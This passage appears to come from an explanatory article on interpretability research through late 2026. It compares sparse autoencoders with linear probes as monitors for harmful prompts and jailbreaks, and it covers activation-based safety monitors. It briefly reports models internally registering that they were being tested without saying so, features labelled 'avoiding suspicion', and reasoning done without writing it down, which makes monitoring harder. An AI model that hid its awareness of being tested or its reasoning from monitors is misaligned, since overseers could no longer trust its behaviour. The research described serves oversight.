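In 2025, Amodei compared the long-term aim of interpretability to an MRI scan that reveals a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He expected interpretability to achieve this within 5 to 10 years but worried that AI might advance faster. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

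The same year, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published discouraging results for SAEs. They trained different classifiers to recognise harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B, using about 4,000 prompts. Some of the prompts included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. They then tested the classifiers on prompts from other sources and on jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They expected a classifier built from a few readable features to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so generalise better.

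Instead, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

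Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma might not represent harmful intent as a single concept. The SAE could then be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts, but the probe is still the better choice for a monitor. Probes also recovered antibiotic resistance in Evo 2 and most cell types in pathology models better than dictionary features did.

The SAE did help the team notice accidental differences in their training data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on this kind of task with simpler methods.

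Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given SAE research a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it recommends choosing a concrete task related to safety, trying simple methods first and measuring success on that task instead of on reconstruction. The team still regards SAEs as a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, but they did not beat a simple steering vector at suppressing Claude's awareness that it was being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, who reports Nanda's view that the most ambitious version of interpretability is "probably dead".

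Some later studies find that SAEs beat simple baselines, but this can depend on the choice of baseline. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two sets of text classification results. SAE features beat a classifier that used only the last token's activation, but much of the apparent advantage disappeared when Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could use every token. In a test of controlling a model's output language, a steering vector computed from raw activations scored 84.5 and one computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two vectors came from different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

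The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody can specify the target concept in advance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE features to explore collections of text, for example to describe how the outputs of different language models differ. Existing tools tend to rely entirely on another language model, and the paper presents SAE features as a cost-effective alternative. A linear probe can't replace SAE features here because training one requires a labelled concept.

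Anthropic has used SAEs in this exploratory way. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the company's work on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to identify features that affected its behaviour. The features' labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". These labels are open to the same doubts as those on protein features, and there is no database like Swiss-Prot to check them against.

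In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the analyses of model internals appear in a section on the reliability of the alignment assessment. They fill about four of the card's more than 200 pages. Reading internals therefore seems to be a check on behavioural tests and is far from replacing them.

Anthropic also uses methods that don't require a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The method doesn't require each concept to have its own direction, so curved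 features should be less of an obstacle. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation produced a description, and that the description may include content that wasn't in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which makes those cases more credible but doesn't resolve the objection for other descriptions.

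Other researchers have returned to studying neurons. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with a study of hidden units in language models. Both come from Goodfire, which also argues for curved geometry. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

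Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. In *Part 2*, the neurons they selected to detect harmful text generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

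If neurons are the right units, an auditor knows how many there are to examine. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has about 459,000 across its 32 layers. But Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a list of neurons isn't a list of everything the model knows.

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term programme to break models down into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team therefore wants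 monitors that read activations directly, along with investigations into why models misbehave. Both can work with an incomplete dictionary or none.
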